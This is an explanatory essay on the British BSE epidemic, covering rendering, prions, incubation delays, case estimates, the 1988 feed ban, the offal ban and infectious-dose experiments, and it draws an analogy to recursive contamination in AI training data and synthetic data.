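# Regulating harms with long latency and recursive contamination, from BSE to AI

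## Background: cattle feed, slow brain diseases and AI training data

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", is a fatal brain disease of cattle that veterinary scientists in Britain first identified in November 1986. Cattle caught it from feed containing the processed remains of other cattle. Some people exposed to the disease through food later died of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a human brain disease that scientists link to BSE. Woodgate and Wilkinson (2020), in *The role of rendering in relation to the bovine spongiform encephalopathy epidemic*, report more than 180,000 cattle with BSE, 4.4 million slaughtered by the end of 2000 and a cost of about £5 billion.

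The British government wrote its first BSE rules without knowing what the infectious agent was, how much of it had entered the food supply or whether it could harm people. Cattle showed symptoms about five years after infection on average, so officials had to wait years to learn whether a rule had worked. A public inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reviewed the record and reported in 2000.

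Some of those conditions now recur in artificial intelligence (AI). Companies train new AI systems partly on the output of earlier ones. Some faults appear only after a system is in wide use, and legislators are drafting rules while experts still disagree about how bad the worst harms could be. How similar the two cases are is an open question, and the answer depends largely on how the cattle epidemic worked.

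### Rendering and meat and bone meal

Abattoirs and farms produce a great deal of animal material that people do not eat: offal, bone, trimmings, and whole animals that died before slaughter. Renderers separate this material into fat and protein. They mince it, then heat it until the cells break down, the fat runs out and the water boils off. They press or spin the solids to remove the remaining fat, then cool them and grind them into a protein-rich powder called meat and bone meal (MBM). Soap and candle makers and chemical firms bought the fat. In the early 1980s MBM was used only in animal feed.

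Rendering plants pool their raw material. Even an old-fashioned batch cooker held one to ten tonnes, and the meal a plant sold could contain tissue from hundreds or thousands of carcasses, so one infected animal could contaminate feed for many herds.

MBM was good feed by the standards of the time. It was about 53% protein by dry weight, and much of that protein passed intact through the rumen, the first and largest chamber of a cow's stomach, to the gut. This suited dairy farmers, who were pushing up milk yields before quotas arrived, and by the mid-1980s some cattle rations contained up to 70 grams of MBM per kilogram of dry matter. The Phillips Inquiry traced the use of recycled animal protein in British feed back to at least 1926, so when BSE appeared, farmers had some sixty years of apparently safe experience with the practice.

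Renderers did change how they made the meal in the decade before. The price of crude oil rose fivefold in the mid-1970s, and drying wet tissue takes a lot of steam. The main British rendering company bought an American design, the Carver-Greenfield system, which minced the material to under 10 millimetres, suspended it in hot fat and evaporated the water under a partial vacuum. Water boils at a lower temperature in a vacuum, so the system needed 0.8 kilograms of steam per kilogram of water removed, compared with 1.35 for the next most common process, and it cut processing costs by about 40%. By 1982 three of these plants handled roughly 30% of Britain's animal by-products. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) approved the process and raised no concerns.

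MAFF judged rendered meal under the Diseases of Animals (Protein Processing) Order 1981, whose main concern was salmonella. The Phillips Inquiry found that testing under the order covered only ordinary bacteria and viruses. Otherwise the industry relied on habit, and operators took meal that felt dry to the hand as properly cooked. The 1981 order let government officers take samples from a plant but did not require processors to test their own product. The Processed Animal Protein Order 1989 introduced that duty and also made processors register, keep their test results and supply information for tracing contaminated feed. So for most of the 1980s, the law did not require records that would let a farmer with a sick cow trace its feed back to the rendering plant.

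Nobody knew in 1986 which rendering processes, if any, destroyed the BSE agent. Researchers in Edinburgh later built small copies of the six rendering systems in use in Europe. They mixed one part infected brain with ten parts ordinary by-products, ran the mixture through each system and injected the resulting meal into mice. They did this with brains from cattle with BSE, then with brains from sheep with scrapie, a related disease. The table gives the results as Woodgate and Wilkinson report them.

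| Rendering system | Shortest time in the system | BSE agent in the meal | Scrapie agent in the meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open batch cooker | 150 minutes | not detected | detected |
| Sealed batch cooker under steam pressure | 20 minutes | not detected | not detected |
| Continuous, vacuum, added fat (Carver-Greenfield) | 10 minutes | detected | detected |
| Continuous drier, normal pressure | 50 minutes | detected | detected |
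| Continuous cooker, normal pressure, added fat | 30 minutes | not detected | detected |
| Low-temperature system, fat removed first | 60 minutes | not detected | detected |

The vacuum system barely reduced the infectivity of the BSE material, which the trial measured at 1.7 before processing and 1.6 after. That gives some support to the popular explanation of the epidemic, that the industry had relaxed its standards to save fuel. But the BSE brains in the trial were less infectious than the researchers had planned, so "not detected" is weak evidence that a process was safe. The scrapie brains were far more infectious, at 4.1 before processing, and scrapie survived everything except the pressure cooker, including the traditional open batch method that the vacuum plants had displaced. Ordinary rendering, old or new, was therefore a poor barrier to this kind of agent. Woodgate comes from the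 rendering industry and has a stake in the question, but the mouse results do not depend on his view.

### Prions and the diseases they cause

BSE belongs to a family of diseases, the transmissible spongiform encephalopathies (TSEs), which leave the brain full of microscopic holes, like a sponge. Others include scrapie in sheep, and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD) and kuru in people. Kuru spread among the Fore people of Papua New Guinea through funeral rites in which mourners ate the dead, so doctors already had an example of a TSE spreading through a closed loop of consumption.

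The agent is a prion, a misfolded form of a protein that healthy animals carry on the surface of their cells. The misfolded form converts normal copies it meets to its own shape, and the abnormal protein builds up in nervous tissue until the brain fails. A prion has no genes, and heat that kills bacteria may leave it infectious. The American neurologist Stanley Prusiner proposed the idea in 1982, and many scientists still doubted it when BSE appeared. *Bovine spongiform encephalopathy*, a reference page of the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), distinguishes classical BSE, which cattle get from contaminated feed, from rare atypical forms that seem to arise spontaneously. The British epidemic was classical BSE.

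Classical BSE has an incubation period of two to more than ten years, and most cases appear at five to six years of age, according to *Possible alignment of the EU BSE surveillance with the new WOAH provisions* (Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026), an opinion for the European Food Safety Authority. The standard tests detect abnormal protein in the brainstem, so they can be done only on dead animals. They detect infection only late in the incubation period, up to about a year or somewhat more before the first signs. For most of its infected life, a cow looks healthy and would test negative if slaughtered then.

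It may nevertheless be infectious. Ackermann, Balkema-Buschmann and colleagues (2017), in *Detection of PrPBSE and prion infectivity in the ileal Peyer’s patch*, fed each of twenty calves, four to six weeks old, 100 grams of brainstem from cattle with BSE. They killed eighteen of the calves at intervals between one week and eight months and injected tissue from the end of the small intestine into the brains of mice that carried the cattle version of the prion protein. Tissue from one calf killed at two months infected 12 of 20 mice. Tissue from two of the six calves killed at four months infected every mouse. None of the eighteen calves showed signs of illness or had detectable prions in the brainstem. The researchers let the other two calves live, and they developed symptoms at 32 and 36 months.

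Injecting tissue into the brain of a specially bred mouse is a far more sensitive test than feeding meal to a cow, so the result does not show that a two-month-old infection would have spread through feed. The calves also swallowed a large dose. What matters for regulation is that tissue became infectious more than two years before disease was visible. A farmer could, in good faith, send a healthy-looking animal to slaughter and pass prions to the renderer.

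### How a five-year delay hides an epidemic

To see the effect of such a delay, suppose that one animal has caught the disease, the total number infected doubles every year, and each animal falls ill exactly five years after infection. After five years, 32 animals have been infected and the first falls ill. From then on, about 32 animals have been infected for each one that has fallen ill. The ratio is 2 to the power L/D, where L is the delay before symptoms and D is the time the epidemic takes to double. If the total doubled every two years instead, the ratio would be about 6, and if it doubled every six months it would be 1,024.

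Now suppose the government stops all new infections on the day the first cow falls ill. Thirty-one more animals will still sicken over the next five years: one in the first year, then two, four, eight and sixteen. A useless measure would produce the same figures over those five years, because no animal infected after the measure would have had time to fall ill. Officials could not tell from the rising case numbers whether they had succeeded. This matters for judging the British ban of July 1988 on feeding ruminant protein to cattle and sheep.

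The real epidemic departed from these illustrative numbers in both directions. Incubation periods vary, and the animals with short ones fall ill first, which lowers the ratio. If half the animals fell ill after three years and half after seven, the average would still be five years but the ratio would drop from 32 to about 15. Early slaughter raises the ratio. Farmers kill most cattle young, and Nielsen and colleagues note that most infected animals die or go to slaughter before they show any sign or detectable trace of the disease. If only one infected animal in five lived long enough to fall ill, the ratio would be five times as high.

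The count also misses some sick animals. The early signs can be as slight as a drop in milk yield or a quiet cow turning aggressive, and no sign is unique to BSE. French researchers compared two methods in the same area in 2000 and found that reporting suspicious symptoms was only about a quarter as sensitive as rapid testing of cattle that had died or gone to emergency slaughter. Vets became better at spotting the disease within six months.

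### The AI terms

A modern AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by training rather than by hand. The program processes a huge number of examples, called training data, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the output closer to what the examples call for. The training data for a language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, include much of the public web, books and computer code. The developer mixes these sources, and the total is more than anyone could read. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, which gives a general model a particular skill or manner.

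Synthetic data is training data generated by an AI model rather than by people or measuring instruments. Some of it enters training sets by accident, when people publish AI-written text on the web and developers later collect it, but developers add much of it deliberately. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, often to get most of a large model's ability into a smaller and cheaper one. Researchers have studied since 2023 whether repeated training on model output makes models worse, a decline known as model collapse.

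A model has open weights if its developer publishes its parameters, so that anyone can download it, run it, fine-tune it or use it to train other models. The developer can correct later versions but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. Provenance is a record of where a dataset or model came from and what people have done to it. Few such records existed for British feed before 1989.

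### What is being compared

The case for comparing BSE with AI rests on latency, uncertain mechanism and circular supply. Latency is the time between an exposure or a decision and the first visible harm. In cattle, biology set this delay, and vets could do little to shorten it. AI has no incubation period, but delays arise because a fault may appear only in conditions that testers did not try, or only after many people have used a model for a long time. More testing can shorten this delay, and testers can examine a model without destroying it. AI regulators seem better placed than MAFF was in this respect.

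The two cases are harder to compare on how well researchers understand the mechanism. In 1986 scientists could not say with confidence what the BSE agent was or how to destroy it. AI researchers can read every weight in a model they hold, but they often cannot explain why the model behaves as it does or which training examples are responsible.

Circular supply appears to be the closest match between cattle feed and AI training data, since in both cases producers feed a system's output back in as input. This allows recursive contamination, in which a fault spreads further each time it goes round the loop. But the loop does harm only if something harmful survives the trip, as prions survived rendering. Experiments are needed to determine what survives the passage from one AI model to the next and whether filters can remove it.

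These features raise three practical questions about AI. Should developers have to keep records of where their training data came from, and would those records help trace a fault? How can developers and governments find harms that surface only after release, when some copies of a model may be impossible to recall? And how strict should rules be before anyone has proved the harm they are meant to prevent?

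## 1985 to 1990: identifying the disease and writing the first rules

BSE reached the government's veterinary laboratory more than a year before anyone there recognised it. In September 1985 pathologists at the Central Veterinary Laboratory in Weybridge, part of MAFF, examined a cow from a Sussex farm where several animals had become nervous and unsteady. Her brain had spongy holes, but she also had other damage, and the laboratory attributed the illness to a toxin. The Phillips Inquiry later counted her as a case of BSE. At the end of 1986 the laboratory examined two more cows with similar brains and concluded that the disease was probably a TSE.

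In December 1986 Raymond Bradley, who headed the pathology department, warned his superiors that a cattle form of scrapie would seriously damage exports and might also matter for human health. For the first half of 1987 MAFF's senior vets kept an embargo on information about the disease. Vets in private practice, who see sick cows first, did not know there was anything new to look for, and no law yet required anyone to report it. The Inquiry criticised the embargo because it slowed efforts to gather cases. A scientific description appeared in the *Veterinary Record* in October 1987.

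John Wilesmith, the laboratory's head of epidemiology, began his investigation in the middle of that year. He and his staff collected the histories of sick cattle and looked for a common factor in breeding, vaccines, hormones, pesticides, contact with sheep, imported stock and feed. Cases were appearing in many parts of the country at about the same time, often only one to a herd, which suggested a shared source rather than infection passing from cow to cow. Dairy herds had far more cases than beef herds, and dairy calves ate more manufactured feed. Feed containing MBM was the only factor that fitted all of this. By the end of 1987 Wilesmith had correctly concluded that MBM carried the disease, and the Inquiry praised how quickly he did so.

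MAFF did not consult the health department until March 1988, about fifteen months after its pathologists had recognised a probable TSE. During that time, no rule stopped farmers from selling cows with BSE for beef. When MAFF asked Sir Donald Acheson, the Chief Medical Officer, what to do about such animals, he advised the government to consult independent scientists.

### The scrapie theory

Wilesmith made three assumptions in explaining his finding about feed. Most people involved accepted them, and the Inquiry judged all three reasonable but wrong. The first was that the cows that fell ill between 1986 and 1988 were the first generation of cases and had caught the disease from another species. The second was that this species was sheep with scrapie. The third was that a recent change in rendering had let the scrapie agent survive, because farmers had fed MBM to cattle for decades without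 visible trouble. He suspected in particular that renderers had stopped extracting fat with solvents, a method that exposed the meal to extra heat.

The evidence fitted together well. Britain had many sheep, and scrapie was common among them. Renderers had changed their methods around 1980, and the ages of the sick cows suggested that exposure began in about 1981 or 1982.

The Inquiry replaced the whole account, concluding that the BSE cases of 1986 to 1988 resulted from several rounds of recycling, in which cattle with BSE were rendered and their remains infected more cattle. The disease had probably started in the early 1970s with a single animal, perhaps a cow with a genetic mutation, though the Inquiry doubted that anyone would ever know for certain. It also concluded that rendering had never been able to destroy TSE agents completely, and the Edinburgh trials supported this. The epidemic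 therefore did not depend on a change in rendering methods.

Other experiments counted against sheep as the source. Researchers injected mice with brain tissue from cattle with BSE. Whichever herd the tissue came from, the mice fell ill after about the same interval and with the same pattern of brain damage, and that pattern matched none of the scrapie strains the researchers had tested. American researchers injected cattle with scrapie and produced a brain disease, but it did not look like BSE.

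The origin remained in dispute. A committee under the Cambridge zoologist Gabriel Horn reported in July 2001 that scientists could not rule out unmodified scrapie as the source. Adam, in *BSE origins remain obscure, but the epidemic is clearer*, described this as overturning the Inquiry's finding that no existing form of scrapie could plausibly have started BSE. But the committee's claim was modest, and it makes only one of Wilesmith's three assumptions tenable again. Scrapie might have infected the first cow, but the disease still became an epidemic by passing from cattle to cattle. Smith and Bradley (2003), in *Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) and its epidemiology*, likewise held that the origin of the first case is unknown and that the epidemic came from recycling the waste parts of infected cattle.

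The assumption that these were first-generation cases mattered most for policy, because the same number of sick cows could mean very different numbers of infected ones. Suppose 1,000 cows fall ill this year, each exactly five years after infection, and ignore early slaughter. If the infection comes from sheep at a steady rate, about 1,000 cattle catch it every year and 5,000 are now incubating it. If it comes from other cattle and infections double each year, 32,000 catch it this year and 62,000 are now incubating it.

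Officials and their advisers reasoned from the steady rate of new cases. The expert working party that the government appointed in 1988 under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, expected about 350 to 400 cases a month and a final total of 17,000 to 20,000, about a tenth of the eventual number. Some of the additional cases were cattle that caught BSE after the feed ban, which the working party had not expected, but many were cattle already infected when the forecast appeared.

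The scrapie theory also reassured people about human risk. The British had eaten sheep with scrapie for more than two hundred years, and epidemiologists had found no link between scrapie and CJD. If BSE was scrapie in cattle, beef ought to be no more dangerous than lamb. But this would not have followed even if the theory had been correct, because laboratory work had already shown that a TSE agent can change its behaviour when it passes through a new species, including which other species it can infect. The safety record of lamb was therefore weaker evidence about beef than officials supposed.

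### How many cattle caught the disease

Officials at the time could count only sick cows. Epidemiologists later estimated the number of infected ones by a method called back-calculation, which their colleagues had developed in the early years of HIV/AIDS, another condition with a long gap between infection and illness. The method rests on one equation. For any year,

recorded cases = the sum, over all earlier years, of (cattle infected in that year) × (chance that symptoms take exactly this long to appear) × (chance that the animal lives that long) × (chance that someone reports it).

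The epidemiologist takes the number of cases from the records, and takes the incubation period and the ages at which farmers slaughter cattle from other studies. The epidemiologist then searches for the series of yearly infections that best reproduces the recorded cases.

The last term causes the trouble. Suppose one infected calf in five lives long enough to show symptoms. Then 20 recorded cases represent 100 infections if vets report every sick cow, and 200 if they report only half. If the quality of reporting stays the same, researchers cannot tell from case numbers alone whether an epidemic is small and well reported or large and badly reported.

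Roy Anderson and colleagues at Oxford published the first comprehensive estimate in *Nature* in August 1996. They calculated that people in Britain had eaten about 446,000 infected cattle before the offal ban of 1989 and another 283,000 by the end of 1995, according to The Irish Times' *729,000 infected cattle entered food chain*. They relied mainly on the recorded cases, which had the weakness just described.

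A second kind of data became available when European governments began testing apparently healthy cattle at slaughter. In *Implications of BSE infection screening data*, Donnelly, Ferguson and colleagues (2002) fitted their model to both the test results and the recorded cases. The tests found more infected animals than the recorded cases alone would predict, so cattle with BSE must have been leaving the herd without entering the records. The researchers tried two explanations. Farmers and vets might have missed or failed to report sick cows, or farmers might have sent infected animals to slaughter early because the disease was already cutting their milk yield.

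Early slaughter fitted the test data better. According to innovations report's *New Study Finds Evidence That Bse Cases Were Missed*, a reprint of the researchers' press release, that version of the model estimated that 1.9 million cattle were infected and that people ate 1.6 million that had not yet shown symptoms. Without either explanation, the model estimated 1.05 million infected and 0.87 million eaten.

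Donnelly and colleagues put the true number of infected cattle at two to four times the earlier estimates, so 1.9 million is near the bottom of their range. They called for more research on the biology behind the figure. Smith and Bradley estimated one to three million. With 180,000 recorded cases, their range implies that vets confirmed BSE in between one in six and one in seventeen infected animals.

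When scientists doubled their estimate of the number of cattle infected with BSE, the expected number of human deaths did not double. Forecasts of vCJD are based on the deaths so far and depend on how exposure rose and fell over the years, not on its absolute size. If people ate twice as many infected animals and the same number died, each animal was half as dangerous as scientists had thought. Arthur (2002) reported this argument from Christl Donnelly in *Scientists double estimate of BSE-infected cattle*. Researchers still use this method, called back-calculation. Nielsen and colleagues used a version of it to predict how many cases European testing will find between 2025 and 2029.

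### The feed ban and compulsory slaughter

In the spring of 1988, John MacGregor, the Minister of Agriculture, had Wilesmith's conclusion and reports of a few hundred confirmed cases, but none of these estimates. In June the government made BSE a notifiable disease, which required farmers and vets to report suspected cases. The same order banned feeding ruminant protein to ruminants from 18 July. The government originally meant the ban to last only until the end of the year, but then extended it.

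The reasoning behind the feed ban was sound whether BSE came from sheep or cattle, since the ban would stop the remains of both from being fed to cattle. It applied only to ruminant feed because nobody had evidence that pigs or poultry could catch the disease from meat and bone meal, and a wider ban would have left renderers with a large amount of meal they couldn't sell. Renderers could go on making meal from cattle, and mills could go on mixing it into pig and poultry feed. The ban therefore depended on each mill and farm keeping the two kinds of feed apart, and many cattle born after it still caught BSE.

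The government announced the ban about five weeks before it took effect, so that mills, merchants and farmers could use up feed they had already made or bought. On the steady-rate view the delay did little harm, because five weeks at 400 cases a month comes to fewer than 500 cows, and nobody at the time had proof that any of them could harm a person. On the recycling view it did much more. If 100,000 cattle a year were catching BSE, an assumed figure but a modest one beside a total of 1.9 million, the delay allowed nearly 10,000 infections. The government could instead have ordered the trade to withdraw its stocks and paid for them. Some suppliers and farmers used the old feed well after July, so the delay was in practice longer than five weeks.

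The next measure removed visibly sick animals from human food. MAFF officials had proposed this early in 1988, but MacGregor hesitated to pay compensation when there was no evidence of danger to people. Southwood's working party first met on 20 June 1988 and immediately advised the government to destroy the carcasses of affected cattle. Compulsory slaughter began on 8 August. Later that year, again on the working party's advice, the government stopped the sale of milk from suspected cases.

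Farmers received half the value of an animal if the laboratory confirmed BSE and the full value if it did not. Critics argued that half compensation tempted farmers to sell a cow at the first sign of trouble instead of reporting her, and the government raised the rate to the full value in February 1990. The 2002 estimates give the critics some support, since the press release concludes that more than half of all BSE cases went unrecognised or unreported. But the early-slaughter model that fitted best does not require dishonesty, because dairy farmers routinely cull cows whose milk yield has dropped, and some of those cows may have been infected.

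### The Southwood Report

Southwood's working party had four members: Southwood himself, the virologist Anthony Epstein, the neurologist Sir John Walton and the veterinary scientist William Martin. None was a specialist in TSEs. They worked part-time for less than a year.

Southwood told the Inquiry that before his working party started, Sir Derek Andrews, the most senior official at MAFF, had said he hoped its recommendations would not increase public spending. Andrews disputed this and pointed out that no record supported it, according to Farmers Weekly's *BSE Inquiry* (1998). The evidence does not show who was right, but if Andrews did make the remark, it did not stop the working party from first advising that sick cattle be destroyed, which was bound to increase public spending.

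Southwood's *Report of the Working Party on Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy* (1989) is dated 3 February 1989, and ministers received it on 9 February. A week later, with the report still unpublished, the junior agriculture minister Donald Thompson told Parliament that "there is no evidence that the disease can be transmitted to humans", according to Hansard (1989), the official record of debates. This was literally true, but TSEs take so long to appear that nobody had yet had time to obtain such evidence. A written answer from Baroness Trumpington, also in Hansard, announced the report's publication later that month.

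The working party concluded that the risk of BSE spreading to people appeared "remote". It relied on the scrapie theory and expected cattle to be a "dead-end host", meaning that the disease would spread no further. It added that if it was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious", and that complete reassurance might take a decade or more.

"Remote" therefore described a small chance of a very bad outcome. If the working party had thought the risk was nil, it would have had no reason to recommend destroying sick cattle and their milk, or to advise manufacturers to keep ruminant offal out of baby food. Manufacturers also used cattle tissue and serum, the clear part of blood, in vaccines and injections, and injection transmits a TSE much more efficiently than eating. The working party had raised this with the medicines regulators, and its description of the risk as remote depended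 on them acting. Farmers Weekly's *Government adviser saw BSE risk to humans in 1989* (1998) reported a private letter of 5 July 1989, five months after the working party signed its report, in which Southwood, its chairman, expressed anxiety about a "moderately high" risk through injected serum. Serum from British cattle remained in use in some products until 1991.

The working party's report did not spell out how much its assessment depended on the scrapie theory, or that it took action on medicines for granted. Southwood also admitted to the Inquiry how much guesswork had gone into the assessment. Guesswork was understandable in 1989, when the experiments that might have replaced it had barely begun, but the report should have made clear which of its conclusions were guesses. Officials and ministers lost sight of the report's warning about extremely serious implications, and over the next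 few years they reassured the public by quoting "remote" as if scientists had established it.

The members had come to think that the trouble went beyond one disease, because feeding animal remains to animals that naturally eat grass opened what they called "novel pathways for pathogens". An early draft of the passage on farming practice urged an end to such practices, but the published version was softer and allowed them to continue if processing could make the material safe. The Edinburgh trials later showed how hard that condition was to meet. A firm statement in February 1989 would not have bound the government, but it would have recorded an objection that applied to any slow agent in animal feed, including those not yet discovered.

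The Inquiry's most serious criticism concerned infected animals that looked healthy. The working party advised the government to keep cows with symptoms out of human food, but it advised no general protection against the same cows in the weeks or months before symptoms appeared, and it did not explain why. The gap is hard to justify on the working party's own reasoning. A TSE builds up gradually in the brain, so the reasons for excluding a cow with symptoms also applied to a cow a month away from showing them.

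By the 2002 estimates, 1.6 million of 1.9 million infected cattle were eaten before they showed symptoms, so a rule limited to sick cattle could at best have dealt with about one infected animal in six. The working party could not have known those figures, but it knew that the incubation period was long and that farmers slaughtered most cattle young, which implied that infected animals without symptoms would greatly outnumber sick ones. The baby food recommendation shows that the members had thought about such animals, since it would have been pointless if only sick cows were infectious.

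### The ban on specified offal

The government closed much of that gap within months. When MAFF officials tried to put the baby food recommendation into law, they found baby food awkward to define, because small children also eat ordinary food. MacGregor decided to ban the suspect tissues from all human food instead. He announced the decision in June 1989, and the ban took effect in England and Wales on 13 November.

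The list of specified bovine offal (SBO) covered the brain, spinal cord, spleen, thymus, tonsils and intestines of cattle over six months old. Scientists had almost no data on where the BSE agent collects in a cow, so they took the list from scrapie research, in which experimenters had tested the tissues of infected sheep and goats one by one. The comparison with scrapie helped here, because the list included the most dangerous parts of a cow.

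The exemption for calves was based on the idea that a young animal would not yet have built up much infection. That was reasonable for the brain and spinal cord but doubtful for the intestine, as the 2017 calf-feeding experiment confirmed. The government extended the ban to calf intestines and thymus in 1994.

The list also left out the dorsal root ganglia, small clusters of nerve cells beside the spine that stay attached to the backbone when a butcher removes the spinal cord. They reached people mainly in mechanically recovered meat, a paste that machines strip from bones under pressure. *Estimation of the Exposure of the UK Population* (Chen and Wang, 2014) collected estimates of how much nervous tissue from each infected carcass got into food by such routes. Spinal cord fell from 3.3 grams before the ban to 1.5 grams after it, while dorsal root ganglia stayed at 27 grams. These amounts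 exclude brain sold as food or added as an ingredient, which the ban prohibited outright, so they understate the ban's effect.

Like rendered meal, recovered meat had the weakness of mixing material from many animals. Chen and Wang describe batches of five to seven tonnes, with about six kilograms from each carcass, so an average batch combined scraps from about 1,000 cattle. They estimate that Britain produced about 5,000 tonnes of recovered meat a year and that 40% of it went into burgers.

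Even so, most of the infected cattle that people ate before the ban were probably in the early stages of the disease, when the brain contains little or no detectable infection. Chen and Wang counted only the cattle most likely to be dangerous, those in their last year of incubation or sick and unreported, using numbers they read off a graph in the 2002 study. They estimated that people ate about 43,000 such animals from 1980 to 1989 and about 237,000 from 1990 to 1996. On those figures, 85% of these cattle were slaughtered after the ban became law, so the safety of British beef in the early 1990s depended largely on how well abattoir workers removed and discarded the listed tissues.

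## 1988 to 1995: why cattle kept being infected after the feed ban

The feed ban of July 1988 reversed the growth of the epidemic. Recorded cases peaked in 1992, about when the ban should have begun to show an effect. The decline after that was slower than expected, according to *Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE) cases born after the total feed ban*, an opinion for the European Food Safety Authority. This was partly because cattle born after the ban, which officials called BABs, were also falling ill. The Phillips Inquiry concluded that thousands of BABs had eaten ruminant protein despite the ban, some from leftover feed and more from feed that mills had contaminated.

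### Leftover feed

The Inquiry found that some mills and merchants deliberately went on selling old feed after the ban (Driver, 2000, *BSE: Feed firms flouted offal ban*). Many of the farmers who used up their stocks had little or no way of knowing whether the feed contained ruminant protein.

BSE was recorded in more than 11,000 cattle born in the last five months of 1988 and some 12,600 born in 1989. If vets confirmed the disease in between one in six and one in seventeen infected animals, as estimated for the whole epidemic, the two groups contained about 140,000 to 400,000 infected cattle. The ratio may have been different for these years, so this is only a rough estimate.

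The number of calves that later became BSE cases fell by about half, from some 2,200 for each month of births in late 1988 to about 1,050 a month in 1989. Dwindling stocks of old feed would produce such a fall, but they can't easily account for all the 1989 infections. Calf feed goes stale, and few farmers can afford to leave it in a shed for a year, so something else was probably already infecting calves.

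### What officials could see, and when

Vets reported the first BSE case in an animal born after the ban (a BAB) in March 1991. The animal was at most 32 months old, young for a cow with BSE, and leftover feed was an obvious explanation. By September 1993 MAFF had confirmed 4,010 BABs, and by January 1995 the total was 15,771. The increase averaged about 735 cases a month, about twice the rate that Southwood's working party had expected from the entire epidemic.

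Most of the early cases in cattle born after the ban (BABs) were in animals born in 1988 and 1989, and leftover feed could plausibly explain those. Only large numbers of cases in cattle born in 1990 or later, when the old feed was gone, would have disproved that explanation, and those cattle took years to show symptoms. The early figures therefore don't show that officials ignored a warning for four years.

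If 10,000 calves had caught BSE in September 1990 and farmers had slaughtered none of them early, about 180 would have fallen ill by September 1993, about 2,000 by September 1994 and about 5,500 by September 1995. This assumes an average incubation of five years, with the spread that researchers later measured in calves they had infected on purpose. An official looking in autumn 1993 for proof that cattle were still being infected despite the ban would therefore have had to find it in a couple of hundred cases among the 4,010 in cattle born after the ban (BABs). In practice there would have been even fewer, because farmers do slaughter cattle early.

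The total number of cases began to fall in 1993 because the ban had prevented a great many infections. This decline was also falsely reassuring, because it made it easy to assume that the remaining cases came from infections before the ban.

### Shared mills

Many of the mills that lawfully kept putting cattle protein into pig and poultry feed also made cattle feed on the same equipment. When a mill switched from pig feed to cattle feed, some pig feed left in the mixers, conveyors and bins got into the cattle feed. *Updated quantitative risk assessment (QRA) of the BSE risk* describes "ample opportunity" for the two kinds of feed to contaminate each other during rendering, milling, storage and transport.

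The quantities look trivial, as an example with assumed but reasonable figures shows. A cow with late-stage BSE and a 500-gram brain goes into a ten-tonne batch at a rendering plant, which yields 2.5 tonnes of MBM. If rendering destroys none of the infectivity, each kilogram of meal carries the equivalent of 0.2 grams of brain. A mill makes pig feed containing 5% of this meal, and 50 kilograms of the pig feed stay in the machinery and mix into the next five tonnes of cattle feed. The cattle feed now contains 2.5 kilograms of meal, or 0.05% by weight, and half a gram of brain. If fifty calves share it, each eats about 10 milligrams of brain over several weeks.

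The risk from that depended on how little infected tissue a calf needed to eat to become infected. In 1988 almost anyone involved would have called it negligible, and nobody at MAFF had asked the scientists who might have had a view.

From 1994 several kinds of evidence, including the location of cases, pointed to the mills. Epidemiologists compared the number of BABs in each county with the county's ratio of cattle to pigs, and found that BABs were disproportionately common where there were many pigs for each cow. Leftover cattle feed would not explain this pattern, since farmers everywhere had stocks to use up. Shared mills would, because mills in pig country handle a lot of pig feed and so make a larger share of their cattle feed straight after a run of it.

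The county pattern was good evidence but not conclusive by itself, because counties differ in many ways besides their pig populations and BSE had never been spread evenly over Britain. Stevenson, Morris and colleagues (2005), in *Area-level risks for BSE in British cattle*, described a strong south-to-north gradient in risk and had to adjust for it statistically before comparing regional influences on cattle born before and after the ban.

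After the Edinburgh rendering trials, officials could no longer believe that most rendering plants destroyed the BSE agent. That belief had made a trace of cattle meal in a calf's ration seem fairly unimportant.

Later evidence from the Netherlands fits the same explanation. The country banned ruminant MBM from ruminant feed in 1989 and found its first BSE case in 1997. Most Dutch cases were in cattle born after the ban, and *Spatial analysis of BSE cases in the Netherlands* attributes them mainly to cattle feed contaminated with MBM from pig or poultry feed. In 1999 the Dutch government ordered mills to separate their production of cattle feed from that of pig and poultry feed.

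France banned MBM from cattle feed in June 1990 and also kept finding BABs. *Case-control study on feed risk factors for BSE cases* compared French BABs with other cattle, allowing for herd size and type of farm. The odds ratio, which would be 1 if feed had nothing to do with the disease, was 6.8 for cattle that had eaten up to three brands of manufactured concentrate and 17.6 for cattle that had eaten more than three. The margins of error are wide (the second figure could be anything from about 6 to 55), but the risk rose with the number of brands, as it would if each came from a mill that might have contaminated it.

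### How little was enough

Lord Phillips said when he presented the Inquiry's report that it considered the failure to realise how small an infectious dose could be the biggest single factor in the spread of BSE. Officials drafting the ban in 1988 assumed that a cow would have to eat a substantial amount of infective material, and they did not consult TSE specialists about this. The specialists had no figure for cattle either, but they could have warned MAFF that nobody knew of a safe amount.

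Soon afterwards, researchers infected a sheep by feeding it half a gram of brain from a cow with BSE. The Independent dated the result to 1990 but misidentified the sheep as a cow. Infection from such a small dose should have raised doubts about the mills, but the rules did not change.

Government researchers tested this directly in the attack-rate experiment, feeding calves measured doses of brainstem from cattle with BSE. A single gram could infect a calf, which was the finding that mattered for policy. Others then gave a second group of calves much smaller doses and observed them for up to twelve years. Konold, Arnold and colleagues (2012) published the final results in *The effect of oral exposure dose on attack rate and incubation period in cattle*. The last column of the table gives the chance of infection from the curve they fitted to all the single doses.

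| Single dose of brainstem | Calves infected | Months until definite signs | Chance of infection on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 g | 10 of 10 | 31 to 60 | 96% |
| 10 g | 7 of 9 | 41 to 72 | 88% |
| 1 g | 10 of 15 | 45 to 73 | 71% |
| 100 mg | 8 of 15 | 53 to 98, and one culled at 127 | 45% |
| 10 mg | 2 of 15 | 56 and 109 | 21% |
| 1 mg | 1 of 15 | 68 | 8% |

The curve gives a probability of infection of exp(−3.01 + 1.12d) / (1 + exp(−3.01 + 1.12d)), where d is the base-ten logarithm of the dose in mouse infectivity units. A gram of this brainstem contained about 3,200 such units. The probability reaches one half at 0.15 grams, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.79 grams. The Inquiry, which did not have the final figures, had written of an amount "as small as a peppercorn".

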